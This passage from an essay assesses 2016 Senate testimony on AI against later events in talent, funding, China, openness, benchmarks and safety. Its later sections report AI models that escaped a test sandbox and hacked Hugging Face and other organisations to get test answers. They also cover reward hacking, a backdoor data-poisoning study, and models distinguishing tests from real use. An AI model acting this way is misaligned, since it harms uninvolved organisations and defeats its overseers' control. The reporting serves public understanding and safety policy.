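Moore also said that a computer science graduate with expert-level AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He based this figure on his experience at Google and gave no method or time period, so outsiders cannot check it. Pay offers a rough test, since a company should not pay people more than it expects to gain from them. According to The Register, Moore told the senators in 2016 that industry was offering academics packages of $2 million to $3 million. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Moore's figure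 was therefore probably too low for the most sought-after researchers. It was never true of ordinary computer science graduates, and the payroll study suggests that beginners now have a harder time finding work.

Brockman also forecast that industry's "insatiable demand" for people with AI training would only increase for the foreseeable future. This was *borne out* at the top of the profession.

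### Did the supply dry up?

Moore's most serious warning was about losing professors, who trained thousands of experts a year. Companies were luring them away, and research money was getting harder to find. If the country lost many of them and didn't keep up the flow of graduate students, he wrote, the supply of American experts would dry up. Spice quotes a less conditional version, in which Moore was becoming worried that the production of young experts would stall, "as will innovation."

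AI experts did move to industry in large numbers. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 41 percent of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, roughly the same share as went into academia. By 2022 about 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia. In 2016 Moore could still write that innovation in AI came mainly from universities, but companies built nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to the index's 2025 edition.

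The supply did not dry up, though. American universities awarded about 64,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in the 2015–16 academic year and more than 108,000 in 2021–22. Innovation did not stall either, but it moved to the companies that had hired the professors and their students. Moore's fear of a stall is *not borne out*. He was right about the departures, but underestimated how much research and training companies could do themselves. Universities did lose their lead in the field, which is a real harm, though not the one he predicted.

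### Federal research money

All four witnesses wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Brockman said unclassified federal spending on it was about $1.1 billion in 2015. He also cited evidence from Jason Furman, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that the best level of spending on basic research would be two to four times the actual level.

Stanford's AI Index put the AI research budgets of civilian agencies at about $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2023. Unlike the earlier figure, this one leaves out defence, so the total increase may be larger than 64 percent, though inflation reduces its value. Congress broadly met Brockman's request to "maintain or increase" the funding, but civilian spending alone had not reached the lower end of Furman's range.

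Private spending on AI has grown much faster than government spending since the hearing. Brockman told the senators that industry had spent $8 billion on AI in the past year and the government $1 billion, according to Engadget. Goldman estimates that companies' capital spending on AI passed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Most of that pays for buildings and equipment rather than research, but the leading experiments run on that equipment, and few universities can afford it.

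### The lead over China

Brockman wrote, "We have a lead, but hardly a monopoly, in AI," which was a fair description of 2016. He pointed out that Chinese teams had won the top categories of that year's ImageNet contest, that South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund and that Canadian researchers had produced some of the methods behind the boom. In the text published by his office, Cruz called the United States the preeminent leader but warned that this "could soon change". He quoted a newspaper report that Chinese internet companies now wanted to compete head-to-head in AI.

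At the end of 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but their lead over Chinese models is much smaller than it was when chatbots first appeared. On one widely used leaderboard, where people vote between two anonymous answers, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index.

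China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best American models of any kind. But for a company or government that wants to run a model on its own computers, the relevant comparison is among open-weight models.

China publishes more AI papers and obtains more AI patents than the United States, but American institutions produced 40 of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese institutions produced 15. Papers are a poor guide to the most advanced work now that the leading companies leave much of theirs unpublished.

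China has gained ground in the competition for AI talent that Moore described. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, examined researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, the share who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 20 to 18 percent. More of these top researchers still worked in the United States than in China, 42 percent against 28, but that lead had narrowed. It depends on people educated elsewhere, so Moore's advice to keep attracting students and researchers from abroad was sound.

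Cruz warned that the American lead could change, which is true of almost any lead, so it is fairer to read him as saying that the United States was at serious risk of losing first place. It has since lost first place in open-weight models but kept it in the best models overall, so the warning is *partly borne out*. According to Engadget, the experts at the hearing also feared that India would overtake American research, which has not happened.

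### Chips and export controls

No witness predicted in a written statement that computer chips would become the main instrument of American policy towards Chinese AI. Horvitz came closest on the technical side, with a short paragraph on hardware and data centres. Moore put processors at the bottom of his diagram of what AI is made of. He also praised the efforts of the 1980s to revive the American semiconductor industry as an example of cooperation between federal and state governments. Brockman's statement does not mention chips. None of the three discussed who could make the most advanced chips, or whether the United States should stop a rival from buying them.

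In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to make them, and it has revised the rules several times since. Before the 2016 hearing, in April 2015, the Commerce Department had already stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers. But in 2016 a university laboratory could still do leading research with a modest number of chips, and skilled people seemed scarcer than chips. The witnesses therefore advised the Senate to win the contest with China by training experts, attracting them from abroad and funding their research.

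## Open research, public measurement and safety

Brockman also attributed the American lead to researchers in the United States sharing their results. "Perhaps surprisingly, the industry labs are publishing everything they discover," he wrote. Publication let companies pool their resources and attract top scientists, and he credited openness with concentrating the world's AI research around the US. At the hearing, The Register reported, he warned that "the biggest risk is that we lose the openness we have."

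Brockman's "everything" was an exaggeration even in 2016. The Register noted that Google and Facebook often published their research, but that Apple had published no papers and no papers showed how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked. Brockman himself wrote that companies kept the details of their products private. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had published its method for playing Atari games but not its work on making Google's data centres more efficient. His sentence was fair as a description of basic research at the most open labs.

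He thought that these companies lost little by publishing, because the inventor of a technique was usually the first to deploy it. The transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, is a difficult case for this view. Google researchers published it the following June, and Google used it in translation and search, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI closed

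Before Brockman testified, OpenAI's founders had discussed becoming less open. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI published the email in 2024, in a post that Brockman signed.

OpenAI gradually shared less of its work. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released that version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a paper but let customers use the model only through its own service. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

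OpenAI also stopped being purely a non-profit in 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money, with a limit on their returns. It needed far more computing power than donations would buy. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must also consider a stated public purpose. The original non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Because OpenAI sold access to its models, it had a commercial reason as well as a safety argument for not giving them away.

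The safety argument against releasing models openly is still serious. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with its trained parameters can remove the safeguards by training it further. Supporters of open release usually reply that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims and leaves defenders with worse tools than attackers.

Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with its own open-source models before OpenAI's staff made contact. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and so also has a business interest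 in open models, said in the announcement by OpenAI (2026) that safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". But one of the models that broke in was a research prototype, and publishing its parameters would have given every attacker the same abilities. The case for openness looks strong for safety findings and models that defenders need, but much weaker for the models best at hacking.

### Open models from China

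As American companies became less open, Chinese companies began releasing their models. In January 2025 DeepSeek let anyone download R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public system. Within two weeks Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Open-weight releases are less open than what Brockman described, because users get the finished model but often not the data or the full method used to make it.

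This history weakens Brockman's claim that openness kept AI research centred on the US, because American companies closed their research and still make the strongest models. Money, chips and universities probably mattered at least as much. Openness also helped Chinese researchers catch up, since they could read the American papers. It may well have attracted scientists to the US in 2016, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of high salaries.

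His warning that openness was at risk is *borne out*, because the leading American companies, including his own, became less open. His claim that the loss of openness was the "biggest" risk is *too vague to score*.

### Fixed tests and what governments measure

Brockman wanted public measures of AI so that people could tell progress from hype. He wrote that fixed datasets were a poor way to measure modern systems, which would act in the real world and change their surroundings.

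SWE-bench Verified shows how a fixed test becomes less useful over time. Models write fixes for 500 problems from real software projects, and each project's own tests check whether the fixes work. The best score was 33 percent when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and about 81 percent by November 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, models had seen some problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

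Brockman's criticism of fixed datasets is therefore *borne out*, though the benchmark failed for reasons he had not given. The Hugging Face incident is a better example of the reason he gave. The models taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability for AI agents, broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. ExploitGym is closer to the competitions Brockman recommended because it lets a system act rather than just answer questions, but a more realistic test can also give a system more ways to cheat.

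Governments have taken up part of his advice. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a second large contest in automated cyber defence from 2023 to 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute measures how long models can sustain a complex hacking operation. The British government also examines how agents behave. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a public log of AI incidents, but the record is rough, and AI wrote the summary in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026).

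Brockman also asked the government to forecast progress and predict when important applications would arrive. Governments have done less of this, and the best-known AI forecasts still come from researchers, companies and independent forecasters.

### "When Skynet goes online"

Cruz asked the panel how worried people should be about AI in general, then rephrased the question as "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Musk was right to fear that AI developers were "summoning the demon". At the time, Musk co-chaired OpenAI, where Brockman worked.

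The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat "given the current state of the art", in CRA's words, and that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Horvitz said it was useful to imagine bad outcomes in order to prevent them. According to Route Fifty, he wanted people to start work early on questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

"Not imminent" was a correct description of the systems of 2016. A program that labelled photographs or played Go could not break into anything. The phrase included no prediction of when or whether danger would come, so the events of 2026 do not make it a failed forecast. Musk later gave Cruz something closer to a forecast, putting the odds of a *Terminator*-style takeover within ten years at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", according to GovTech.

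On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their maximum capability. It later found that they had also used four accounts on four other online services. It shut down the prototype and called the incident unprecedented.

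Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three in which Claude models had hacked real organisations, the earliest from April (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is about one run in 47,000, but two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The OECD entry attributes these cases to badly configured test environments, and Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had deliberately tried to escape.

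The models were told to break into a fictional target, and they responded differently to signs that the target was real. SecurityBrief US reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the systems as real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 suspected they were real but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped.

OpenAI's models were pursuing a high score on a test, unlike Skynet, which turned against people to protect itself. Still, the incident shows how far the field has moved since Moore testified. He told the senators that AI could only search the space people prescribed for it, but in July 2026 the models found their answers outside that space.

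### The problems the witnesses named

Horvitz gave the fullest account of what could go wrong. Among his concerns were:

- costly actions that nobody intended
- systems that modify their own settings and machinery
- systems that influence people's beliefs without their noticing
- attackers who plant false or biased examples in training data
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, as in a partly automated car

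Moore wrote that traditional methods of verification, which means proving that a program will meet its specification, were "not fully applicable to systems that learn and continually improve." A proof about today's version may not hold after more training, and nobody can write an exact specification for something like a helpful answer. Moore called for a new science of safety and for test beds. Horvitz was more hopeful about extending verification, with monitoring while the system ran and a stated, tolerable probability of failure. Moore's doubt has held up for large language models, because developers test and monitor them but cannot prove that they will behave as intended.

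Brockman and Horvitz both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published five months before the hearing. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic. The paper turned a vague worry about accidents into five research problems and used a cleaning robot to illustrate them:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster and its goal mentions only dirt.
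- Reward hacking: if the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can cover the mess up or switch off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot must learn from limited feedback which objects to throw away and which to keep.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

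The Hugging Face incident was large-scale reward hacking with a side effect for another company. The paper was mainly about systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, but reward hacking also occurs in language models, which developers now train that way too.

Researchers have tested Horvitz's concern about manipulation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured how much their opinions changed. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it which rhetorical strategy to use, up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive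 also tended to make them less accurate. The study shows that developers can build systems to change people's beliefs, but it did not test Horvitz's further point that such influence could be undetectable.

His warning about training data has firmer support. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to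 poison. But the planted behaviour was harmless, and the leading models are much larger than any in the experiment.

Horvitz correctly called both manipulation and poisoning "feasible". He also forecast that people would use AI more often where mistakes can kill. This forecast is *borne out*, though it was an easy one to make.

### Meetings, tests and fines

Brockman asked for regular meetings between government and industry, so that officials could say what they needed to know and companies could monitor it. The United States eventually went further, and its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has agreements with the main American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed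 in May 2026. Officials can examine a model before and after its release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

The July incident exposed a gap in testing before release, because the damage happened during a test. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report serious incidents only when these occurred outside structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report the July incident, which the bill's sponsors cited.

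More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. It comes close to the broad monitoring of the field that Brockman wanted. The report warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Models can also get this distinction wrong, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it mistook a real system for a test.

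Moore predicted that without progress on regulation, AI would stagnate or, more likely, American inventions would "take root abroad". Neither happened, although Congress has passed no general law regulating AI. But the forecast is *too vague to score*, because Moore did not say how much progress would be enough, and several states did write rules for driverless cars, the example he had used.

The European Union chose binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order corrections. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers cover American companies that offer models in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*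 cites a report that found the planned staffing and budget of the office responsible for enforcement inadequate.

The summer's hacking incidents may be the first big test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies questions in October and could open formal investigations in December or January. The law exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption protects a company whose experiment breaks into someone else's computers.
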